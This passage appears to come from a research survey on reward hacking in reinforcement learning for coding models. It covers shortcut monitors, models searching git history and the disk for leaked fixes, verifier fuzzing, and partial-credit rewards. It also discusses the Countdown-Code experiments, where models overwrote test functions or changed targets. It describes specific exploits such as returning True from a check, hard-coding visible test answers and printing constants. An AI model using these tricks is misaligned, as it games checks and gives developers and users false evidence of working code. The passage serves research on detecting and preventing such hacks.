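| Passed, no shortcut flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, shortcut flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Shortcut flagged, passed or not | 37.76% | 1.31% |

The total pass rate was almost 8 points lower with the monitor, so a developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated more. In the run without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of passes relied on shortcuts. Late in that run, the rate of clean passes fell sharply.

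The 20-point gain in clean passes probably overstates the gain in skill. Every flagged pass counts as a failure, although the unmonitored model might have solved some of those tasks if it hadn't looked up the answer. The same monitor was also used for both the penalty and the score, so a shortcut it missed would count as a clean pass. But the known shortcuts almost disappeared once they stopped earning reward, which is good evidence that the reward had been sustaining them.

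### Searching for an answer that isn't there

Gui tested whether models look for a leaked fix even when there is none to find. The 20 tasks came from three large open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed all later versions from the projects' histories, blocked the network and made the environment read-only, so that a model could only inspect the code and propose a fix. Nine models attempted each task three times.

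Nearly every model still searched for the answer, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. The searches escalated in three tiers:

- **Project history:** the model looks through other branches for versions later than its own copy, or tries to fetch them over the network.
- **Git's raw storage:** it lists stored objects that no branch points to, in case a deleted fix is among them.
- **The rest of the machine:** it searches temporary folders, installed packages and caches for a newer copy of the source or for the hidden tests.

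In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to fix a timing bug in Linux's networking code. It reasoned that benchmarks often copy a project at an old version and may fail to remove the fix. It checked the original repository's branches, looked for orphaned versions, tried to reach kernel.org, and searched the disk for cached source packages. It settled for its own plan only after trying all of these.

Eighteen of the 20 tasks had at least one flagged action. The other two, correcting an email address in a header and adding a file-type label, were among the easiest, which fits a wider pattern of cheating on hard problems. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui reports separately as a baseline, made no clear attempt to cheat on any task. Its only flagged action was querying installed packages on a task about build settings, where that is normal work.

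Some of the flags are debatable for the other models too. Listing the system's header files falls in the most severe tier, although a programmer might do it for innocent reasons. Runs like DeepSeek's are more convincing because the model wrote down what it was looking for.

Gui argues that this is a shortcut the models learned in training environments that did leak the answer. The study covered only finished models, so the claim about their training needs other evidence.

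*Maco-RL* and *MiMo-V2.6* both report leaks in coding environments and models that used them. A smaller MiMo-V2.6 model was among those Gui tested. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-32B was trained by reinforcement learning on software tasks with the fixes left in the history, and the model tended to earn reward by looking at them. In the Qwen Team's comparison, penalizing such shortcuts nearly eliminated them.

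But a model could also search for the fix without having learned to do so from outcome-based rewards. Programmers routinely check how a newer version of a project handled a bug, and models learn from what programmers write. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) notes that the public environments for SWE-bench Pro expose the fix to any agent that reads the project's history during ordinary exploration. Removing the later versions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.45% to 50.58% and GPT-5.4's by 3.32 points, while several other models' scores hardly changed. The leak helped much more when the prompt told models to inspect the history, and Qwen3-Coder-Next then scored 21.12% higher than in the cleaned environment.

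*Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) found that telling three open-weight models to construct original solutions drastically reduced shortcuts, with little effect on how well they solved problems. Some of the searching may therefore happen because models treat it as allowed. That doesn't rule out a learned habit, since an instruction can override one.

Gui takes Claude Opus 4.8's clean record as a sign that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. But Cursor, a company that sells competing coding models, had an automated auditor examine 731 attempts by the same model, run as Opus 4.8 Max. In 57% of them, the model found the accepted fix or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it mined the Git history. Perhaps the model uses an answer that is easy to reach but doesn't keep looking when the network is closed. A clean result in a sealed environment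 doesn't show how a model behaves in an open one.

The direct test would be to train two copies of one model, one with leaks and one without, and then put both in a sealed environment like Gui's. None of these studies did that. The evidence makes it likely that leaky training strengthened the habit of searching, but not that it created the habit.

### Faults that developers can fix before training

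Developers can close many of these openings while still grading only the end result. For *Maco-RL*, they deleted history, build files and installed copies of the project that could reveal the answer, and restored protected test files before scoring. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the verifier for Reflection's Beam runs each patch in a separate environment, so changes the model made to its own environment don't carry over. But closing every opening is hard. *MiMo-V2.6* reports finding many exploit paths that its existing procedures had not covered.

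The verifier is also a program and can have bugs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) looked for them by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs to see where it goes wrong. Ray wrote a weak and a strict verifier for each of three kinds of task, ran both on the same deliberately wrong results, and recorded where they disagreed. One weak verifier accepted the first matching number anywhere in an answer. If the right answer were 28, it would accept "28 seems plausible, but the final answer is 30".

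| Type of result | Wrong results the weak verifier accepted | Largest single improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answer | 100 of 120 | Requiring a marked final answer: down to 28 |
| Structured request to another program | 437 of 500 | Checking the values in the request: from 374 to 187 |
| Short program | 55 of 100 | Ignoring printed text and checking returned values: down to 26 |

Adding the remaining checks brought all three counts to zero on these cases. The high starting rates are weak evidence about verifiers in use, because Ray planted the bugs and wrote the wrong results to trigger them. Ray also tested an existing open-source checker, math-verify, which accepted 10 of 60 results that the strict standard rejects. In all 10, the right value appeared in the text without a properly marked final answer, so whether this is a bug depends on the format a developer wants.

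A search program needed very little feedback to find a planted bug. It drew answers to a mathematics task from a fixed pool and received only whether each one earned reward. It found a rewarded wrong answer within two tries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four tries in all of them. A simple learning rule then shifted probability toward answers that had earned reward. With the weak mathematics verifier, the rule reached an average reward of 0.97, but only 17% of answers were correct. With the strict verifier, average reward was 0.91 and 91% of answers were correct.

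Ray didn't train a language model, so these numbers can't be used to predict how fast a model would find a bug. They do show that a developer can find such bugs with little effort before training starts. But fuzzing only tests whether the verifier judges results correctly, so it doesn't protect against a copied fix, which produces a correct result.

### Putting a judge on the route

Catching a copied fix means examining how the model got it, which often takes judgment because the same history command can be normal exploration or a search for the answer. The usual objection to using a judge is that models can learn to hack it, which is why DeepSeek-AI preferred simple checks. The Qwen Team saw this when training models to build web pages. Judges that read the source code or looked at fixed screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and the models learned to write longer and longer code.

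Judges make mistakes even without such pressure. The panels of language models in *Shortcutting the Fix* agreed with human reviewers 87.8% of the time. If a judge also penalizes suspicious reasoning, a model can avoid the penalty by leaving that reasoning out while still using the hack.

Much of the objection no longer applies if the judge can only take reward away. In Beam's training, a model-based judge examined submissions that had passed the tests and gave zero reward to those it classified as hacks. A hack that fools such a judge earns no more than it would have with the tests alone, so the judge creates no new way to get reward. However, it sometimes rejects an honest solution.

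Suppose 10 of 100 passing rollouts are hacks, and the judge catches 80% of the hacks but wrongly flags 5% of the honest solutions. On average, 2 hacks and 85.5 honest solutions keep their reward, so the share of hacks among rewarded rollouts falls from 10% to 2.3%.

The benchmark GSO asks models to make real software run faster without breaking it. When its developers added a judge with written criteria, they found that up to 30% of a model's attempts were hacks that the correctness tests had missed.

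The two hacks that get past the judge in the example matter more if they are always of the same kind. That kind of hack then earns a reward every time, as it would with a persistent gap in the tests, and training can reinforce it. The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model improves, which is why it kept adding patterns to its monitor during training.

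## All-or-nothing reward and reward for the fraction of tests passed

The February task gave a reward of 1 for passing all three tests and 0 for anything else. A developer could instead reward the fraction of tests passed. The expected answers were 28, 29 and 29, so a program that returns 29 for every year would get two thirds of the full reward without applying any calendar rule. In the original group of four, that program's advantage would rise from −0.58 to +0.45, and training would make the model more likely to write it.

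If a program passes $k$ of $T$ tests, the two rewards are

$$R_{\text{all}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{frac}} = \frac{k}{T}$$

Both are outcome rewards.

Some developers also reward steps that come before passing a test. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 for being valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the fraction of tests passed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), a program earns partial credit when its output contains expected messages such as "loaded data". *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead rewards the fraction of tests passed and adds a bonus of 2 for passing all of them.

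### One group of eight under both rewards

Suppose a program must decide whether a maze has a route through it, and the suite has ten tests. Four are small mazes with a route, and six are large mazes without one. The model samples eight rollouts. One prints "no" for every maze and passes the six large ones. Three use a correct method that is too slow for large mazes, so they pass only the four small ones. The other four crash on every test.

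Under fractional reward, the mean is 0.225 and the standard deviation is about 0.233. Under all-or-nothing reward, all eight rollouts earn 0.

| Rollouts | Tests passed | Advantage, fractional | Advantage, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 that always prints "no" | 6 of 10 | +1.61 | 0 |
| 3 honest but slow | 4 of 10 | +0.75 | 0 |
| 4 that crash | 0 of 10 | −0.96 | 0 |

Fractional reward reinforces the constant program more than twice as strongly as the honest programs. Under all-or-nothing reward, the model learns nothing from this group.

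If a fast, correct program replaces one of the crashing ones, its advantage under all-or-nothing reward is +2.65, and every other program gets −0.38, including the constant one. Under fractional reward, the correct program gets +1.98, but the constant program still gets +0.76 and the slow programs get +0.15. A shortcut that passes 60% of the tests keeps a positive advantage as long as the group's average is below 60%. On a task the model can learn, the average eventually exceeds 60% and training starts to suppress the shortcut, but on a harder task the shortcut can keep getting a positive advantage.

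All-or-nothing reward can also reinforce test gaming. Suppose the eighth program isn't correct but replaces the grader's check function, as program D did in the February task. It gets the same +2.65 advantage, and the three honest but slow programs get −0.38. On a task where no honest attempt passes every test, the first program rewarded may therefore be a complete exploit. Fractional reward would still give the exploit +1.98, but the honest programs would keep a slightly positive advantage.

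### Small credits can have large effects

A credit of 0.2 can reinforce a program as strongly as a full reward of 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same number leaves the advantages unchanged. If one program in eight earns 0.2 for running without an error and the other seven earn 0, its advantage is +2.65, the same as a lone correct solution would get. The 0.2 counts as a small reward only in groups where another program earns more.

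Reinforce leave-one-out (RLOO) behaves differently because it subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts without dividing by the standard deviation. Under RLOO, the program with the small credit gets an advantage of 0.2, while a lone correct solution gets 1.

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, tested this kind of credit with GRPO. They trained Qwen3 4B on competitive programming problems to write programs in Lua, a language with little public training data. The main run used all-or-nothing reward. Two further runs also gave a reward of 0.2 to any program that finished without an error but printed a wrong answer.

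| Run | Solved, held-out Codeforces problems | Solved, LiveCodeBench problems |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 24.76% | 23.00% |
| With 0.2 credit, first run | 13.33% | 18.57% |
| With 0.2 credit, second run | 15.62% | 20.16% |

During training, reward from the small credit grew faster than reward from full solutions. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues inspected outputs and found that the models often announced a "draft" answer and then submitted a program that ignored the problem, for instance by printing "0". The LiveCodeBench gap may be partly chance, because two repeats of the ordinary setup scored 19.87% and 21.58%. The Codeforces gap is much larger, and together with the inspected programs it is good evidence that the models learned to get the small credit.

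This experiment tested a reward for running, not for the fraction of tests passed. A program that prints "0" earned the 0.2 even if it passed no tests. The staged reward in *SecureCodeRL* would give such a program 0.6. Similarly, a program can earn the credit for printed messages by printing "loaded data" without loading any data.

Rewarding only valid syntax can also make a model worse at coding, though this doesn't happen with every model. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, trained four models with one kind of reward at a time. Two of the models write code from left to right, and their scores changed slightly when only valid syntax was rewarded. The other two are diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several passes. One of these, DiffuCoder, got worse on all five benchmarks, and its HumanEval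 score fell from 65.2% to 49.4%, while the other had mixed results. Ouyang and colleagues suspect reward hacking, but they didn't test for it.

### What the test suite pays for

The ten maze tests also show which other programs each reward would favor. Suppose the problem statement gives two of the small mazes with their answers, as programming contest problems usually do, and the grader includes both in its ten tests.

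| Program | Fractional reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the two visible answers and crashes on other mazes | 0.2 | 0 |
| Uses a correct method that is too slow for large mazes | 0.4 | 0 |
| Prints "no" for every maze | 0.6 | 0 |
| Stores the two visible answers and prints "no" otherwise | 0.8 | 0 |
| Prints "yes" for small mazes and "no" for large ones | 1 | 1 |
| Stores all ten answers, after finding the test file | 1 | 1 |
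| Solves every maze in time | 1 | 1 |

Under fractional reward, special-casing increases the reward even when it covers only a few tests, and the gains from separate tricks add up. Storing two answers and guessing the rest earns twice as much reward as the legitimate but slow method. A model can also stop at the easy cases. If a further improvement would pass only one more test in ten, the model gains little from attempting it and loses reward if the attempt breaks something that already works.

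All-or-nothing reward gives nothing for any of these partial tricks. It still gives full reward to the program that bases its answer on the size of the maze, because size happens to predict the correct answer in this test suite.

How serious each problem is depends largely on three features of the test suite. The first is how often the expected outputs repeat. Under fractional reward, a program that always prints the same answer earns the share of tests that expect that answer. If a developer tested the February function on every year of the 400-year calendar cycle, a program that always returns 28 would earn 76% of the reward, because 303 of the 400 years are common years. On a task whose answers are long, varied numbers, such a program would earn almost nothing. Developers can reduce the reward for repeating one answer by putting several cases into each test and requiring all the answers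 to be right. With four mazes per test and an even, random mix of answers, a program that always prints "no" would pass one test in 16.

The number of different situations in the suite also matters, and adding tests doesn't always increase it. Adding nine more small mazes with a route would have no effect on all-or-nothing reward if every program that passes one passes them all. But it would lower the constant program's fraction from 6 of 10 to 6 of 19 and raise the slow program's from 4 of 10 to 13 of 19. Adding nine more large mazes without a route would instead raise the constant program's fraction and lower the slow program's. The fraction therefore depends on how many near-copies of each case the suite contains.

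Real test suites do contain many tests of the same difficulty. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B passed each test in TACO, a collection of competitive programming problems. They called a test easy if more than 80% of the model's programs passed it. Before any training, 53% of the problems had suites in which over 90% of the tests were easy. In suites like these, a program can earn most of the fractional reward without handling any of the cases that make the problem hard.

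The third feature is how many of the graded tests the model can see. Under fractional reward, a lookup table of answers to the visible tests earns credit for the fraction of graded tests that are visible. Under all-or-nothing reward, it earns nothing if it fails even one hidden test. When every graded test is visible, the table earns full reward under both schemes. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving credit for passing only the public tests, and their models were very likely to hard-code the answers to those tests.

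A model trained on the fraction of tests passed shows the same behavior. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, read 700 programs that their trained model wrote for 175 LiveCodeBench problems and found a hacking pattern in 60 (8.6%). Of these, 56 hard-coded sample inputs and outputs, and four printed a constant or a similarly empty guess. All but one of the 60 failed every hidden test, and the exception also contained a correct general algorithm.

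The hacks therefore contributed almost nothing to the benchmark score, which counts only programs that pass every test. All-or-nothing reward would have given the 59 failures no reward. But Wu and colleagues didn't train a second model with all-or-nothing reward, so their results don't show that fractional reward caused the 8.6%. A model that can't find a solution might submit the sample answers under either reward.

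### Why training teams chose one or the other

In April 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues released DeepCoder-14B-Preview, a coding model trained on 24,000 problems. They used all-or-nothing reward partly to discourage hacking. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, the rule was meant to keep the model from printing memorized answers to public tests or handling only simple edge cases.

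All-or-nothing reward is only as reliable as the tests. The DeepCoder team required at least five tests per problem and rejected popular datasets that were too simple or had poor coverage, as The Decoder reports in *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*. For problems with many tests, a program had to pass the 15 most challenging ones within 6 to 12 seconds. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, the team judged difficulty by input length. Long inputs help expose slow programs but can miss short, awkward cases. If only the six large mazes in the maze suite were kept, the program that always prints "no" would earn full reward.

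Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues chose all-or-nothing reward after seeing models exploit the alternatives. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes the same choice for problems that average hundreds of tests each. Its reward is 1 for passing every test and −1 for a wrong answer, which gives the same advantages under GRPO as rewards of 1 and 0.

Researchers usually give partial credit because all-or-nothing reward leaves too many groups without a training signal. Wang and colleagues found that in 60% to 70% of groups in their all-or-nothing run, every program received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. These include groups in which every program passed, so the figure doesn't show how often the model failed completely. *SecureCodeRL* uses staged credit for a more specific reason. Many failed programs had crashed or printed nothing, and the reward was designed to encourage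 the model to fix those faults first.

Wu and colleagues point out that fractional reward also tolerates mistakes in the tests. Language models wrote their tests, and a vote among several generated solutions set the expected outputs. In a check on real problems, 5.27% of the outputs chosen this way were wrong. One wrong output in a suite of 20 lowers a correct program's fractional reward by 5%. Under all-or-nothing reward, the correct program gets no reward, and only a program that reproduces the mistake can get any. All the rollouts in a group are scored on the same tests, so a loss that affects them equally also cancels out of their advantages.

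That argument is strongest for suites that nobody has checked carefully. When Wu and colleagues had people audit 150 of their generated tasks, 12.7% had wrong expected outputs. Almost all of these errors were empty expected outputs, which a simple filter could remove. A team that filters its tests this way has less need for fractional reward to reduce the effect of wrong tests.

### Controlled comparisons

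Partial credit makes more groups useful, so it should help models learn to solve problems unless it also teaches them something unwanted. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models on 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode, in pairs of runs that differed only in the reward. Each run had 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. They scored the models on 403 held-out problems.

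The table shows the share of single attempts that pass every test and the share of problems that at least one of 16 attempts solves.

| Model and algorithm | One attempt: all-or-nothing | One attempt: fractional | 16 attempts: all-or-nothing | 16 attempts: fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
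| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With one attempt, the models scored almost the same under the two rewards, except for Qwen3-4B, which scored 2.2 points lower under fractional reward. With 16 attempts, scores were about 2 points lower under fractional reward in all four pairs. Fractional reward sped up early learning for the first model under GRPO, but the lead disappeared as training went on. The early gain was weaker under RLOO, perhaps because RLOO doesn't enlarge small differences in partial credit.

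Lack of signal can't explain the result, because 47.2% of the programs in groups where fractional rewards differed scored strictly between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether that signal pointed toward correct programs. On 392 tasks where none of the model's 16 programs passed every test, they applied one small training update based on the fractions and measured how much more likely a known correct solution became. The change was close to zero because some programs in a group pushed the model toward the correct solution, others pushed it away, and the effects largely canceled.

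In one of the paper's examples, the task is to compute the product of all the numbers in a grid except one, modulo 12,345. A brute-force program multiplied everything into one huge number, divided, and passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program was closer to the efficient solution and needed a smaller repair, but it had a logical error that earned it a lower fractional reward than the brute-force program.

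To see how common this is, Li and colleagues had a language model sort the failed programs into those that a small fix might save and those on an unproductive path. The failed programs included both kinds in 318 of the 392 tasks. In 116 of these 318 (36.5%), the best program on an unproductive path scored higher than the best fixable one. The share stayed between 28.8% and 37.4% when they changed the instructions or the judging model.

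These figures are not hacking rates, because the unproductive programs include genuine attempts that are too slow or use the wrong algorithm, as well as programs that special-case the tests. The slow maze programs would count among the genuine attempts. The experiment shows that the fraction of tests passed is an unreliable guide to progress, but it doesn't show how much of that unreliability comes from gaming.

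Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with Qwen3-8B, which had up to four attempts at each problem and saw the test results of its earlier attempts. Replacing all-or-nothing reward with the plain fraction of tests passed lowered the score on Codeforces problems from 31.61% to 29.41% and on LiveCodeBench from 30.50% to 29.64%. The score rose by less than half a point on two of the other three benchmarks. They, too, counted how many problems the model solved and did not count hacks.

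None of these comparisons isolates hacking, because special-cased programs and honest mistakes both fail hidden tests. The runs with a 0.2 credit come closest, because the researchers read the programs and saw the exploit, but they didn't count how often it happened or test a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed. The evidence suggests that partial credit encourages some hacks that all-or-nothing reward does not reward, and that it has brought little lasting benefit on these benchmarks. No one has yet measured how many more hacks it produces.

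### Weighted and hidden tests

One response is to keep partial credit but give hard tests more weight. In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) square the fraction of tests passed, so the first few tests a program passes count for little. Squaring helps a nearly finished program, but it doesn't distinguish an honest program from a shortcut. In the maze group, it raises the constant program's advantage from +1.61 to +2.10 and lowers the advantage of the honest but slow programs from +0.75 to +0.45.

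Wang and colleagues weight each test using the model's own results. A test gets less weight if many of the group's programs pass it, and even less if the suite has many tests of similar difficulty. In their example, a suite has 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, and another passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. The first program scores higher on the plain fraction of tests passed, 0.82 to 0.50, but the second scores higher on the weighted reward, about 0.41 to 0.14.

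Wang and colleagues combined this with an all-or-nothing reward, which raised the score on Codeforces to 40.44%, from 31.61% with all-or-nothing reward alone. Li and colleagues saw no such gain from a simpler scheme with fixed weights, which scored 40.4% with one attempt, against 40.6% for all-or-nothing reward. Their other variant, 256 steps of fractional reward followed by all-or-nothing reward, also scored 40.6%. The two studies differ in several ways, including whether the model could revise its programs, so comparing them doesn't show which part of Wang and colleagues' method produced the gain.

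Weighting tests by difficulty can also reward a rare trick as if it were progress. Only one of the eight maze programs, the constant one, passes the large mazes, so those tests are treated as hard and get more weight. Under the formula of Wang and colleagues, the constant program would earn about 0.78 before the all-or-nothing part and each honest but slow program about 0.47, a slightly wider ratio than under the plain fraction. If the constant program became common, the tests it passes would be treated as easier and get less weight, so the scheme limits such a trick only after it has spread.

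Hiding tests works against a different set of shortcuts. If the grader scores only hidden mazes, storing the visible answers earns nothing under either reward. A program that always prints "no" doesn't use the visible tests, so hiding them doesn't change its reward. To reduce that reward, the developer has to change the mix of mazes or stop giving partial credit.

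## Where the first exploit comes from

Training can strengthen only what the model samples. The model therefore has to write a hack like program D, which replaced the grader's check function, at least once before any reward has favored it, so that first hack must have a cause other than the reward.

The idea for the first exploit may come from pretraining. Web text includes test framework manuals that explain how to skip tests, and programmers routinely replace a function with a stand-in while they test something else. Program D does the same thing to the grader. On this account, a model has already learned all the techniques needed for a hack when reinforcement learning starts, and only has to combine them.

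The first exploit could come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers often fine-tune a model on solutions written by a stronger model, called the teacher. If the teacher sometimes cheats, the student learns to imitate the cheating along with everything else, so it doesn't have to discover an exploit itself.

The prompt or the environment can also reveal an exploit. A prompt may describe a loophole outright, or the working folder may contain a test file that the model can edit. If none of these helps, the model may still find an exploit by chance, because sampling is random and a long training run takes millions of samples.

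### How rare a hack can be and still turn up

If each rollout has a probability $p$ of containing a certain hack, the chance that at least one of $N$ rollouts contains it is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

A run of 500 steps, with 32 tasks per step and 8 rollouts per task, produces 128,000 rollouts. If a hack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in each rollout, it has about a 72% chance of appearing at least once during the run. If its chance per rollout is 1 in 10 million, that falls to about 1.3%. The table also includes two larger runs, with the rollout counts of DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Beam.

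| Probability per rollout | 128,000 rollouts | 5.3 million rollouts | 100 million rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.3% | 41% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01% | 0.5% | 9.5% |

Ordinary testing before training can't detect hacks this rare. If a developer samples 500 rollouts and sees no hack, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, the upper end of a 95% interval. A model that showed no hacks before training could therefore have been hacking once in 200 rollouts or once in a billion.

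The formula uses a fixed $p$, but $p$ differs between tasks, and training changes it. Reinforcing honest solutions can make a hack less likely before the model samples it, though a hack can become more likely if training reinforces a habit of looking around the working folder.

Modest influences can also make a hack much more likely when it takes several unusual choices. Suppose the model has to open the test file, decide to edit it, and write an edit that works, and each step has a 1 in 50 chance of happening once the previous one has. The whole hack then happens once in 125,000 rollouts on average. If something raises the chance of each step to 1 in 10, the hack happens once in 1,000.

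"The model found the hack by exploring" and "the hack was already in the prior" are partly the same claim. These algorithms explore by sampling from the model's own distribution, so anything the model finds had some probability beforehand. But a language model gives a tiny probability to almost any text, so almost any hack is in the prior in that weak sense. The disagreement is about how likely the hack was at the start, what made it that likely, and whether training first had to make some earlier step more common.

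### Eight models and an editable test

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment where they could count hacks exactly. It uses the arithmetic game Countdown, in which a player must combine the given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. In one example, the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10, the target is 57, and a correct answer is 83 − 96/6 − 10.

The model gets two files. `solution.py` contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and `test.py` contains the function that checks it. The model must return both files. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test accepts the returned solution. The true reward is 1 if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. Training uses only the proxy reward.

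Khalifa and colleagues count a rollout as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. In this environment, a rollout has to change the test, the numbers or the target to get that result, so honest mistakes aren't counted as hacks.

The environment strongly hints at the exploit. The prompt includes the whole test, a request for edited versions of both files, and a statement that the model will be rewarded only if the test passes. It doesn't forbid changing the test.

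Even so, only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly with GRPO learned to hack. The models came from the Qwen and Llama families and had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The two that hacked, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, began at about the point where their true reward stopped rising. The other six got better at the arithmetic.

The reported rates don't show whether those six runs never sampled a hack or sampled a few that training didn't make more common. Based on the listed settings, each run made more than 100,000 rollouts, so even a hack with a 1 in 100,000 chance per rollout would probably have appeared at least once.

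### What a few cheating examples changed

Next, Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 example solutions. When o4-mini couldn't find a correct expression, it occasionally rewrote the test. The researchers kept all 15,599 solutions that earned the proxy reward, of which about 1.2%, or roughly 187, were hacks. They then fine-tuned the resistant models on this set and repeated the reinforcement learning.

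Hacking rates were still close to zero after the fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning they climbed to between 80% and 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and both models hacked more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Their true reward fell as they stopped producing correct solutions they had produced earlier. The hacking rate stayed near zero throughout for Llama-3.1-8B, and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

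The most informative run used the same setup but with the hacks removed from the examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then hacked at a rate near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and its true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any version. The difference came from the model's prior, since the test was just as easy to overwrite and overwriting it would still have earned reward on problems the model couldn't solve.

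Developers commonly filter teacher solutions by outcome, as Khalifa and colleagues did, but this can't remove hacks because every successful hack passes the filter. Filtering can even raise the share of hacks. Suppose a teacher makes 1,000 attempts at hard problems and produces 100 honest solutions, 10 hacks and 890 failures. The filter removes the failures, so hacks go from 1% of the attempts to 9% of the remaining examples.

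IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* also describes cheating passing from teacher to student. Fine-tuning a student model on the output of a model that had learned to cheat made the student cheat more often. Models that had learned one exploit also tended to discover others more quickly, so a model may end up using hacks that its training examples didn't show.

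### The dose and the form of the hack

Khalifa and colleagues tested how much contamination matters by making sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. They fine-tuned three small models on each set and then applied the same reinforcement learning. The table gives approximate hacking rates late in training.

| Model | 5% hacks | 10% and 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80%, reached sooner |
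| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of hacks drives the effect. But they kept the size of the set fixed, so the number of hacks rose with the share, from 100 to 400, and the effects of the two can't be separated in this test. A comparison across their experiments, however, supports their conclusion. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on about 187 hacks among 15,599 examples, but reached about 80% after training on only 100 among 2,000.

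Training on honest examples may make a model less likely to hack. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached a hacking rate of about 60% with no example solutions, compared with 19% after training on 100 hacks and 1,900 honest solutions. Perhaps the honest solutions taught it enough arithmetic that it had less to gain from cheating.

The examples seem to have determined the form of the hacks as well as their frequency. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been exposed to o4-mini's hacks, almost every hack overwrote the checking function. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained only with reinforcement learning, every hack changed the target.

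On the problem with the target 57, the 7B model wrote that no solution existed and replaced the check with one that always returns True. The 3B model tried 96 + 83 + 6 − 10, got 175, and changed the target to 175. Neither found the correct answer. The 3B model already had an expression and its value, so it only had to change one number to turn a failed honest attempt into a hack. That may be how a model with no examples to copy arrives at its first hack. But the models also differ in size, so the examples alone may not explain why their hacks took different forms.

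### From an arithmetic game to ordinary programming

A model's experience hacking one kind of task can supply its first hack on another. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval and a set of LeetCode problems, neither of which appeared in the training. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. They then used a language model, gpt-5-nano, to flag programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed answer.

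Among HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that was flagged rose from 4% for the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41% at the end of reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 3% to 38%. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. On the harder LeetCode problems, the final rates were between 10% and 14%.

The models went beyond the hack that the Countdown training had rewarded, which was overwriting the test. In one HumanEval problem, the trained model fitted its program to the tests it could see. The function had to return the largest proper divisor of a number, and the visible tests used 3 and 7, whose largest proper divisor is 1. The model returned 1 for every number, with a comment that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass.

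Some of the transfer may depend on the prompt, which kept the two-file format and the statement about reward. The flags are also imperfect, since gpt-5-nano and human readers had moderate to substantial agreement. But when Khalifa and colleagues penalized hacks during the Countdown training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. This indicates that much of the effect comes from the hacking itself rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

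### Knowledge from documents and prompts

Other researchers have supplied the first hack on purpose to study what hacking does to a model. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, training models on coding environments from the company's production runs. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe that study's two methods and repeat them with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

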